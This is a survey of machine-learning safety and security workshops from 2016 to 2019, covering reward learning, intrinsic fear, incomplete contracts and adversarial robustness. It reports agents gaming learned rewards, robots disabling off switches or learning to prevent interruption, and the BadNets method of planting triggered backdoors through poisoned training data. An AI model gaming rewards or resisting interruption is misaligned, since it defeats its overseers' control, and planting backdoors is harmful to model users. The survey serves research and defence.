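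Missing features are a worse problem than irrelevant extra ones. Suppose a car compares three routes only by duration and toll: 20 minutes and 2 euros, 30 minutes and 3 euros, or 40 minutes and 4 euros. Its owner orders the middle one because of the view. No weights on time and money make the middle route strictly better than both others, so the car treats a sensible order as a mistake and picks another route. In simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 true features, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still gained from their autonomy. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should prefer too many features to too few.

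They also proposed a test. For an initial period the robot obeys every order, but after each one it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. A maximum likelihood robot with an adequate model should almost always choose the same action. If it does so too rarely, it probably lacks features that matter, so it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test is a small but practical answer to the call's question of how a system can detect that its model is misspecified. However, the simulated people fit the paper's model of human error, and real people may make quite different kinds of mistakes.

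### Intrinsic fear

Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, asked for something more modest than an agent that never causes a disaster. They wanted one that would stop repeating disasters it had already experienced. They worked with deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate $Q(s, a)$, the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, training moves the estimate towards a target,

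$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\gamma$ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards.

Once the agent has learned to behave safely, it stops having accidents, so they gradually disappear from its training data. The network uses the same parameters for all states, and as training adjusts them to fit the common, safe states, its estimates for the rare, dangerous ones drift. Eventually the network gives the dangerous action a high value again, and the agent has another accident. An agent that stored a separate value for every state in a table would not forget in this way, but a table is impractical when there are very many states.

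Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this in a game they called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hillside at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward for each turn equals the position, but going past 1 means falling off and ending the game. The optimal policy is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. A DQN quickly found a near-optimal threshold, but as training continued, it kept switching between that policy and always moving right, and it never stopped falling off.

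Their remedy was a second network, the danger model, which estimates the probability that a state will soon lead to a catastrophe. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the last few states before it go on a list of dangerous states and the earlier ones on a list of safe states. The number of states that count as dangerous is the "fear radius". Each training batch for the danger model draws half its examples from each list, so catastrophes remain half of what it sees however rare they become in practice. The agent then learns from a modified target,

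$$y^{\text{IF}} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda\, d(s'),$$

where $d(s')$ is the danger model's estimate for the new state and $\lambda$, the "fear factor", sets the size of the penalty. (Lipton and colleagues left $\gamma$ out when they wrote down the modified target, although their ordinary one includes it.) In Adventure Seeker they set $\lambda$ to 40. An estimated danger of only 10% therefore costs the agent 4 points, in a game where no turn earns more than 1.

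The second test was Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In runs of several million steps, an ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With a short fear radius, some agents with intrinsic fear had only a few hundred, but others did badly. In the bad runs, the danger model warned of danger just five moves before the pole fell, too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues lengthened the radius to 20 moves, but early in training every attempt lasted fewer than 20 moves, so every state counted as dangerous. They solved this by increasing the penalty gradually over the first million steps. In both games the agents with intrinsic fear did far better than the ordinary ones. Showing an ordinary DQN its past failures more often did not help.

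A later version of the paper added three Atari games and reported higher rewards in all of them. In Seaquest, where the player must avoid fish and surface for oxygen, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more but died about as often as the ordinary one, despite its penalty for danger.

The method requires someone to recognize catastrophes when they happen, and the agent must have some to learn from. That is acceptable in a game or a simulator, but not for a car that might hit a pedestrian. Setting the fear radius also took trial and error, which would be harmful if each error were a real accident. Still, of the three papers, this was the closest to the reliability side of the workshop, since it traced a safety failure to a known weakness of neural networks and tested a repair.

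### Dragan's talk and the count of 29 papers

Anca Dragan, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, gave an invited talk on the afternoon of the Barcelona workshop, *Learning Reliable Objectives* (2016). Neither the conference's page for the talk nor its workshop book has an abstract, so little beyond the title is certain. The title fits the value learning questions in the call, and no other talk on the programme was so plainly about a system's goals. Her group had work at another workshop the same day on the reverse problem, how a person can tell what a robot's objective is. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, Huang, Held and colleagues selected the examples of a robot's behaviour that would best reveal its reward function. They allowed for people drawing inexact conclusions from what they see, and found that the examples also needed to cover a wide range of behaviour.

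CSER, one of the sponsors, wrote that the workshop "featured 29 cutting-edge papers in AI safety". Only eight paper titles can be found, five from the 15-minute talks listed in the workshop book published by NIPS (2016) and three from the papers Krakovna described. The programme also had seven invited talks, which would bring the total to 15. The book also lists three sessions of "poster spotlights", in which authors briefly introduce their posters, but neither the book nor NeurIPS's page for *Poster Spotlights III* (2016) names the posters.

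The number itself is plausible. If 29 papers were accepted and five became talks, 24 were left for the spotlights, or eight in each of the three sessions. The third session lasted 15 minutes, so each spotlight would have had just under two minutes, which is a normal length.

The description "in AI safety" is more doubtful. The five talks were about a checklist for testing production systems, classification under distributional shift, exploitable bugs in machine learning software, predictions from self-interested experts, and a debugging tool. All five fit a workshop on reliability, and some bear on near-term safety, but a reader of CSER's sentence would probably expect papers closer to Krakovna's three. The most likely explanation is that CSER counted every accepted paper. Krakovna's three would then be about a tenth of the total, although she described her list only as "some papers" and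 may have left others out.

Krakovna's full list had six papers from across the conference, four under inverse reinforcement learning and two under safe exploration. The first group included the main conference paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and the second included a method by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause for exploring an unknown environment without getting into irreversible situations. She considered inverse reinforcement learning promising but said she would like to see more varied safety work at the next NIPS.

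## Long Beach, December 2017: the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop

Four months after the Sydney workshop, the series changed its name to Aligned Artificial Intelligence. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt, David Duvenaud, David Krueger and Anca Dragan ran the workshop on Saturday 9 December 2017, at NIPS in Long Beach. In *Deep Safety* (2017), a review of the conference published by the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna called it "a more long-term-focused version" of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild.

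Value alignment had been one of seven subjects at the Sydney workshop on reliability, but that workshop's abstract had left it out. The abstract for *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* was almost entirely about it. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues named three challenges in value alignment: learning complex rewards that reflect human preferences, engineering reliable systems, and coping with the limited rationality and incomplete information of both systems and users. The second challenge included distributional shift, misspecified models and adversarial data, which had taken up much of the earlier calls.

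The programme had six half-hour talks, three contributed talks, a poster session with 12 presenters and a closing discussion of open problems. Two of the contributed talks would have fitted the earlier workshops. Anqi Liu spoke about covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, and William Wang spoke about classifiers given unfamiliar images. The third was "Finite Supervision Reinforcement Learning", by William Saunders and Eric Langlois.

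Krakovna had wished for more varied safety work after the 2016 conference. A year later, she had the impression that near-term safety was "now mainstream" and that long-term safety was slowly getting there. She worked on long-term safety, so she was well placed to notice the change but also had reason to welcome it. She summarized four papers on value alignment from across the conference. In one, Amin and colleagues studied an agent that infers preferences that stay the same across many tasks. They proved a limit on the number of mistakes the agent makes if it can choose its own training tasks, and showed that no such limit exists if it can't. The other three papers were closely related to talks at the workshop.

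### Adversarial examples for a reward function

Ian Goodfellow gave an invited talk, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2017), at the conference's security workshop. At the alignment workshop the next day, he argued in *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* (2017) that anyone who wants to use alignment to guarantee safety probably needs to solve adversarial robustness first.

He began by relating alignment to a familiar task, image classification. If alignment means learning and respecting human preferences, then an image classifier already attempts it, because it learns how people prefer to categorize images. The way classifiers fail is therefore evidence about how machines that learn preferences are likely to fail.

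Reinforcement learning researchers had begun to replace hand-written reward functions with models of what people prefer. Paul Christiano, who spoke after lunch, had worked with Jan Leike and others on one of the papers in Krakovna's review. In their method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The agent learns a reward function from many such choices. This works for goals such as a backflip, which people can judge but might not be able to demonstrate. Goodfellow accepted that human feedback makes reinforcement learning work, but asked whether it makes it robust.

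He argued that maximizing a learned reward puts the reward model in the same situation as an attack does. The agent looks for whatever the model scores highly, whether or not the score is right, and so tends to find the model's adversarial examples.

An invented example shows how a very accurate reward model can still fail. An assistant plans deliveries for a shop, and a reward model trained on the owner's ratings scores each plan. The values of ordinary plans are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the model scores them perfectly. But one plan in 10,000 has an odd feature that makes the model score it 15 when it is worth −100. The model's average error on random plans is about 0.01 points, so it would pass almost any ordinary test. The assistant examines some random plans and carries out the one with the highest score.

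| Plans examined | Chance of choosing a bad plan | Average score from the model | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 13.2 | −59.5 |

A little searching raises the true value a great deal, to a peak of about 9.3 when the assistant examines about 30 plans. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while the true value collapses, so an owner who watched only the score would think the assistant was still improving.

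An obvious safeguard is to have the agent act cautiously when it is unsure. Goodfellow cited a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as relying on this, probably *Inverse Reward Design*, which treats the designer's reward function only as evidence of what the designer wants. If the training environment contained no lava, reward functions that penalise lava, ignore it or reward it would all have led to the same behaviour in training, so the agent considers all three possible and avoids lava when it first meets some. Krakovna found the results encouraging but pointed out that such an agent might avoid anything new, including valuable things such as gold.

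Goodfellow objected that models are often much more confident about adversarial examples than about ordinary inputs they get right. A robot that is 99% sure the lava is a red carpet has little reason for caution. The previous year's off-switch research had the same weakness, because a robot bypasses the switch when it is confident and wrong. Goodfellow's argument is a reason to expect this often, since a search for high rewards tends to find cases where the model is confidently wrong.

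That afternoon, Wang presented *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017). The team trained a standard neural network to recognize handwritten digits, then mixed the test digits with 31,460 characters from other alphabets, removing those that looked like digits. Ideally, the network would have had low confidence on all the other characters, so that a user could screen them out with a threshold. But 343 of the 5,644 images it classified with the highest possible confidence were not digits, so even the strictest threshold left an error rate of 6.1%. On digits alone, a suitable threshold had given perfect results on about 90% of the images. About 1% of the characters from other alphabets got top confidence, even though nobody had searched for ones that would fool the network.

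Wang and colleagues proposed training a separate image generator for each digit. Each generator produces the closest match it can to the image being classified, and the system chooses the digit whose generator came closest. If no generator gets close, the system can decline to answer. The better of two versions got 98.35% of ordinary digits right, and with a strict enough threshold its errors on the mixed set fell to zero. The ordinary network was more accurate on digits, so the researchers also tried using the generators to decide whether to answer and the network to choose the answer. This combination did at least as well as the network alone at every threshold.

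They measured closeness as the sum of squared differences between pixels. They wrote that a neural network might judge similarity better, but warned that the search could exploit the network by finding images that look nothing like the original and still score as highly similar. This is a small-scale example of Goodfellow's problem in a system with no agent or reward function.

Goodfellow's claim was conditional because he doubted that alignment was the best route to safety. People have different values, some people have bad ones, and people can cooperate without being fully aligned. He thought that principles such as low impact and reversibility might be easier to get right than a model of human preferences. But an agent that uses a learned model to predict its impact could find adversarial examples for that model too.

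He also considered having an agent imitate things people have liked before instead of maximizing their approval, which is easier but still notoriously difficult. He joked that one image generator had learned that people think cats are furry animals accompanied by floating symbols, presumably because so many cat pictures online have captions.

### How much the argument assumes

In the delivery example, the risk depends on how many plans the assistant searches. If a safeguard caught nine out of ten bad plans, the chance of choosing a bad plan in a search of 10,000 would fall from 63% to 9.5%, but a search ten times as large would bring it back to 63%. A reward model that is good enough for one agent can therefore be dangerous with a more capable one.

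The kind of search also matters. Someone attacking an image classifier can often use the network's parameters to calculate which pixels to change and by how much. A reinforcement learning agent usually tries actions and receives a score. It can also reach only the situations that its actions can bring about, which may not include the ones that fool the reward model.

Goodfellow told the audience that adversarial examples within a norm-bounded limit "are not the real problem", and that alignment researchers should study the inputs that reward maximizers will actually visit. Yet the two defences he presented were for image classifiers. Thermometer codes change how pixel values enter the network, and ensemble adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples made with other networks. He reported large improvements but said there was "a long road ahead". His evidence came from image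 classifiers and from attacks on reinforcement learning agents, so he was arguing by analogy when he extended it to agents that exploit their own reward models.

The argument is also strongest when the reward model stays fixed while the agent trains. If people keep rating the agent's latest behaviour, each exploit becomes a training example as soon as somebody notices it. Poor robustness then means people have to supply more ratings, but it need not make the final agent unsafe. This reply is strong for tasks like writing summaries, where a bad result does little harm and a reader can usually spot it. It is much weaker if the first bad plan is disastrous or if the raters are fooled too.

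Robustness would not solve reward hacking by itself, either. The boat-racing agent was trained on the game's own score, with no learned reward model, and it exploited that score by circling for points. A perfectly robust model of the score would have rewarded the same circling.

Later researchers kept the argument but narrowed it. Panellists at the 2019 workshop in New Orleans described reward gaming as a search for adversarial examples, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019). *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) distinguishes between the main system and the helper models that developers use to align it, such as a reward model. It argues that an aligned main system is not necessarily dangerous if outsiders can fool it, but that a main system that can fool its helpers might never become aligned. It rates a range of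 alignment methods by whether the main system could exploit a helper and would have an incentive to, and finds at least some risk in all of them. The ratings are the writers' own judgments and don't measure how often the problem occurs, but they show where to look for it.

### Judgments that take days

Leike gave the last talk of the day, *Learning Reward Functions* (2017). The conference published only the title, but given his work with Christiano, he probably discussed rewards learned from human feedback.

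Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute spoke before him on "Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment". His slides *Predicting Slow Judgment* are probably from this talk, since Ought, which worked with him, describes them on its project page *Predicting Slow Judgments* as slides for a NIPS 2017 workshop.

Evans wanted an agent to take the action that a person would approve of after, say, five days of thought. Nobody can spend five days thinking about each of thousands of training examples, so developers are tempted to use signals that are easy to collect, such as snap judgments or advertising revenue. He warned that an agent that optimizes such signals may do well at first but will eventually diverge from what people would want on reflection. He proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, and training a model to predict the slow ones from the quick ones.

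He and his collaborators tested the idea on two kinds of question. Some were estimates, such as whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. Others were about whether a politician's statement was true, and participants could use a search engine. People gave a probability after a few seconds and revised it three times, with a final limit of 320 seconds for estimates and 540 for politics. In the pilot results, the average of the quickest judgments was right 59% of the time for estimates and 56% for politics, compared with 51% and 52% for always giving the more common answer. The slowest judgments were right 79% and 65% of the time.

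A reward model that perfectly reproduced the quick political judgments would therefore be wrong on 44% of the statements, however robust it was. Goodfellow worried that an agent would find errors in a model of human judgment, while Evans worried that the judgments themselves might be poor. Extra time only partly helped in the pilot. On the political questions, even the most accurate fifth of participants did not improve after about 200 seconds.

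### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Southern California, compared reward functions with contracts. The written version of her talk, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), starts from the ideal of a complete contract, which would specify an agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write such a contract, and even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Most of the reasons for such gaps have a counterpart in machine learning.

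| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | Designers did not foresee a side effect |
| Writing every term would cost too much | Engineering a fuller reward would cost too much |
| A court could not verify what happened | No known method can learn the right reward |
| The parties plan to renegotiate later | Designers plan to revise the reward later |

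Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore look for the best incomplete reward function, much as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

One result they borrowed is that it can be better to reward a measurable task less than one could. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the example of paying teachers a fixed salary, because a bonus for test scores would draw effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Self-driving cars have a similar problem with speed and cooperation. Suppose a car has 10 units of effort to divide between the two, and each is worth the square root of the effort it gets. The car's sensors detect only a third of its cooperative acts, so cooperation earns a third of the reward it should. If the designer rewards speed at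 full value, the car puts 9 units into speed and 1 into cooperation, for a true value of 3 + 1 = 4. If the designer cuts the reward for speed to a third as well, the car divides its effort equally, for a true value of about 4.5.

They also drew on a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. Someone with an off switch has formal authority over a robot but needs to know when to press the switch. The robot's incentives to share what it knows therefore matter, as well as its incentives to disable the switch.

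In another talk, Hadrien Hendrikx presented *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues on incentives that arise between machines. Earlier work had called an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns an equally good policy whether or not people interrupt its training. But suppose one self-driving car follows another. Whenever a person stops the front car, the rear car has to stop too, so it may learn to prevent the interruption, even if each car is indifferent to interruptions of its own driving. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition for groups, which requires interruptions to leave the dynamics of the whole system unchanged.

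Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly argued that human contracts work because they rely on so much that isn't written in them. Their example, from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was a robot that moves boxes across a room. If its reward function covers only boxes, the robot will knock over a vase that appears in its path. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes will walk around the vase, because she knows that a court might make her pay for it, that her employer might fire her, and that she would feel guilty. Lawyers call unwritten obligations, like the one to avoid the vase, implied terms.

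A designer can't simply add a rule about vases, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, nobody will mind a broken vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore wanted AI systems to learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to count that condemnation against those actions. They distinguished this from learning an individual's preferences, because norms arise from the interaction of many people.

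Krakovna thought the research direction very interesting but suspected that specifying an objective is harder than writing a contract, because people who make a contract share some common sense that artificial agents did not have at the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield in effect agree, since they mainly propose building the common sense she said was missing. The comparison with contracts is therefore more useful for explaining why reward functions will have gaps than for explaining how to fill them. A system that predicts condemnation is also a learned model, so Goodfellow's problem returns: an agent that treats the model's predictions as penalties will favour wrong actions that the model fails to detect.

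*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would need a reward for every possible pair of input and output. One part of Krakovna's objection is weaker for language models, because they have learned a good deal of common sense from text and can usually explain why a removal worker should avoid a vase. But they will not necessarily act to avoid disapproval, even when they can predict it.

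Satinder Singh presented an approach that requires much less common sense. The published version, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), considers a robot that may change only those features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted, but can ask about others. The robot picks the question that minimizes its maximum regret, which is the most it could lose compared with knowing all the answers.

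Suppose a robot has to cross a house to turn off a switch. A route over the carpet is worth 10, one through a closed door is worth 8, and one that disturbs nothing is worth 3. The robot can ask about the carpet or the door, but not both. If it asks about the carpet and the user says no, it takes the safe route and may have lost 5, because the door might have been allowed. If it asks about the door and the user says no, it may have lost 7. It should therefore ask about the carpet. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), by the same researchers, reported that their method found better questions than the best known heuristic and was much faster than a more exhaustive search. However, the robot can ask only about things its model includes, so it will not ask about vases if the model omits them.

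## Robustness and security workshops outside the safety series, 2017 to 2019

On 8 December 2017, the day before the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop, Jacob Steinhardt helped to run another workshop in Long Beach. NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and Computer Security* lists his co-organizers as Nicolas Papernot, Bo Li, Chang Liu, Percy Liang and Dawn Song. Security researchers had been meeting at the conference long before the safety series began. The organizers of a 2007 workshop, described in NeurIPS's *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, asked whether machine learning could work well when opponents manipulate the training data and keep changing their methods.

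Steinhardt and his co-organizers argued that machine learning had no science comparable to that of traditional computer security, which relies on well-defined attack models and proofs. They blamed the variety of possible attacks, the difficulty of tracing where a system's data come from, and the lack of suitable formal definitions of security. Their *Call for Papers* covered spam detection, data poisoning, adversarial examples, stolen models and formal verification. It also invited strategic analysis of "present or future security / misuse risks". Allan Dafoe gave one of the seven invited talks, on international security and the AI revolution.

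Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $6,771 for the workshop under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, although neither the abstract nor the call contains the word "safety".

### Backdoors in outsourced models

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which won the award for best attack paper, considers people who don't train their own models. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay a company to do it or download a trained model and adapt it. A careful user tests the model on private examples and accepts it only if it is accurate enough.

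Gu and colleagues showed that a dishonest supplier could pass this test with a model that contains a backdoor. Such a model behaves normally unless the input includes a trigger chosen by the supplier, such as a particular sticker. The supplier creates the backdoor by poisoning the training data with mislabeled examples that contain the trigger, so the network learns this exception along with the ordinary task.

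They first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They trained a separate model for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normally trained network's, and the trigger failed to produce the intended wrong answer at most 0.09% of the time.

The second test used photographs of American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger.

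| Model | Average accuracy, no sticker | Accuracy on speed-limit signs, no sticker | Stop signs with sticker classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square trigger | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb picture trigger | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower picture trigger | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues called the averages comparable, which is fair, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points. A user who checked each type of sign and knew how accurate a clean model could be might have become suspicious, though most users would have no clean model to compare with. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

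Retraining did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues adapted a model with a backdoor to Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish images. Its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for an equivalent model without a backdoor. Strengthening the backdoor lowered accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the trigger, but also to 68.3% on ordinary signs.

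One question in the New York call for papers was how anyone can be confident that a system will keep performing well. More testing of the usual kind doesn't help with a backdoor, because the user's test images never contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if adversarial examples were solved, since neural networks are meant to recognize properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently. The attack requires a dishonest supplier, so choosing a trustworthy one gives users some protection, but it doesn't protect them from ordinary distributional shift.

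### The dispute over realistic attackers

Gu and colleagues stated who their attacker was and what the attacker controlled. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most papers on defending against adversarial examples had not done so convincingly. They found that well over fifty recent papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may add a change $\delta$ with norm up to $\varepsilon$, and wins if the classifier then misclassifies the changed input.

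Gilmer and colleagues set out five levels of freedom that an attacker might have and looked for a real situation to match each.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody could tell | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that would not make a person suspicious | A television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
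| Any input that carries certain content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The usual rules come closest to the first row of the table, the only one without an example. People watching an illegal stream don't mind if the picture has an odd border, and a spammer writes the message from scratch. The most common motivating story was a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also blows signs over, so the car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

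They proposed a simple check called the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier gets an ordinary input wrong. Many defences made this easier because they raised the error rate on ordinary inputs. If a defence raises that rate from 1% to 5%, for example, an attacker who submits random images until one is misclassified needs 20 attempts on average instead of 100.

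Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence for handwritten digits, by Madry and colleagues. It was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to any pixel, and nobody had broken it within that limit. When Gilmer's team altered only the background, but by any amount, the digit stayed perfectly readable and the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, and required a median of six attempts and no knowledge of the model.

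Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the paper, although he had helped to establish the rules it criticized. The paper also gives a reply to the criticism, which is that he and his colleagues had intended norm-bounded changes as a toy problem and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder ones. Marking a classifier's answer on a new image requires knowing the right answer. If the new image is very close to one that a person has already labelled, a researcher can assume that the label still applies and can generate any number of test questions automatically. If the new images are further away, a person has to check each one.

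In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues wrote that the best defences more or less optimized for the test and did not seem to generalize to other threat models. Success on the toy problem, resisting a restricted set of changes to an input, had also proved hard to evaluate. Finding the worst allowed change exactly is computationally intractable in general, so researchers ran a search for bad changes and reported how often it succeeded. A weak search makes a defence look stronger than it is, and later work had shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their inventors reported.

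Goodfellow recorded two reservations in the paper. He considered research on small changes useful basic science if it revealed something about how networks work. He also disagreed with his co-authors about the test set attack, because the number of errors a classifier makes matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Researchers should estimate how often an attacker will be present and choose a model accordingly. If a defence raises the ordinary error rate by $a$ and lowers the error rate under attack by $b$, it reduces the total number of errors when the share of inputs that come from attackers is above

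$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ is 2 percentage points and $b$ is 40, the threshold is 4.8%. For adversarial logit pairing, a real defence, the paper put the threshold at 7.1%, assuming that attackers kept to the norm limit.

The two sides disagreed less than the paper's tone suggests. Gilmer and colleagues criticised only papers that claimed to improve security. The reply that norm-bounded changes are a toy problem justifies studying them, but it does little to support a claim that a defence protects a car. Goodfellow had already made a similar point about learned reward functions at the alignment workshop, and he called for wider threat models again in New Orleans in 2019.

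### Montreal, December 2018

The next security workshop met five months after that paper appeared. In their abstract, reproduced in NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning*, the organizers conceded that most work had focused on a small set of applications and threat models. Papernot chaired the workshop and Florian Tramèr co-chaired it, with Kamalika Chaudhuri, Matt Fredrikson and Steinhardt. NeurIPS (2018) lists 30 accepted papers, three of which had appeared elsewhere. The keynote, by danah boyd, was on a sociotechnical approach to security, and another speaker discussed law and adversarial machine learning.

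Open Philanthropy paid for travel and a best paper award. It also recommended a $100,000 gift for security research by Tramèr and his supervisor, Dan Boneh. Open Philanthropy said that such research probes the worst-case performance of learned models, and called it a promising way to ensure that models are "doing the right thing".

Two of the accepted papers examined logit pairing, the kind of defence behind the 7.1% figure. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye evaluated its robustness, and Mosbach and colleagues wrote "Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks". If a defence only makes the search for bad inputs fail, its real benefit $b$ is smaller than it appears and the threshold rises. In the example above, cutting $b$ from 40 points to 10 would raise the threshold from 4.8% to 16.7%.

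Sven Gowal of DeepMind presented interval bound propagation, which avoids this problem by calculating limits on the effect of any allowed change instead of searching for a harmful one. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. One unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$, which must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Another computes $x_1 + x_2$, which must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. The network subtracts the second result from the first and adds 0.5, and a positive total means "stop sign". The total can't be lower than 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.1, so no allowed change can alter the answer.

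This bound is safe but lower than the true minimum of 0.3, because it combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second, although no single input produces both. If the network added 0.3 instead of 0.5, the calculated minimum would be −0.1 and the method would fail to certify a robust answer. The gap can grow from layer to layer, which is one reason to use the bounds during training, as Gowal and colleagues did, so that the network learns to keep them tight. A certificate of this kind shows that even a better search could not find a change within the norm limit that alters the answer. It doesn't answer Gilmer and colleagues' objection, because it doesn't cover changes outside that limit.

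Other papers came closer to the subjects of the safety series. "Sever", which Steinhardt co-wrote, was about training models robustly, which relates to the corrupted training data that the Barcelona call had covered. Csaba Szepesvári spoke on "Rigorous Agent Evaluation", an adversarial approach to finding an agent's catastrophic failures. Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, 1,000 random runs have only a 1% chance of revealing a failure. If a tester can pick starting situations in which failure is 1,000 times as likely, the same number of runs will almost certainly reveal one.

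### Two workshops on the same day in June 2019

ICML held two relevant workshops in Long Beach on 14 June 2019. ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019) describes one, whose organizers hoped to reach a consensus on a rigorous framework for attacks and to characterize what makes a system secure and private. It had 33 posters, on subjects from encrypted data to stolen models. In one poster, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang reported stronger poisoning attacks that broke defences based on removing suspicious training data. Stuart Russell, who had also worked on the off-switch game, co-wrote another on attacking reinforcement learning agents.

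ICML's workshop book (2019) lists ten organizers: Papernot, Tramèr, Bo Li, Boneh, David Evans, Somesh Jha, Liang, Patrick McDaniel, Steinhardt and Song. Five of them also belonged to a research centre that McDaniel led at Penn State, according to *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a page from a University of Virginia research group. Security workshops therefore had an institutional base outside the conferences. ICLR's *Related Workshops* lists more that followed.

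Yixuan (Sharon) Li, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dan Hendrycks, Tom Dietterich and Justin Gilmer ran Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning in Hall B. Much of their programme would have fit the Reliable Machine Learning calls. Its four areas were algorithms that withstand changes in the input data, well-calibrated confidence, robustness to adversarial and ordinary corruption of inputs, and applications such as self-driving cars and medical imaging (ICML, 2019). The organizers did not mention objectives or human values.

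Their example of the first problem was a network that classifies handwritten digits and confidently labels a picture of a cat as a digit. A standard classifier divides its confidence among the ten digits and cannot output "none of these". Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing such inputs, for instance with a confidence threshold like the one Wang and colleagues had tested in 2017.

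Detecting unfamiliar inputs is less useful when they are rare, because most of the alarms can be false. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six alarms are false. A person who has to check them all may well stop paying attention. Developers can also measure the detection rate only on unfamiliar inputs they thought to collect, and the detector may do worse on the ones nobody expected.

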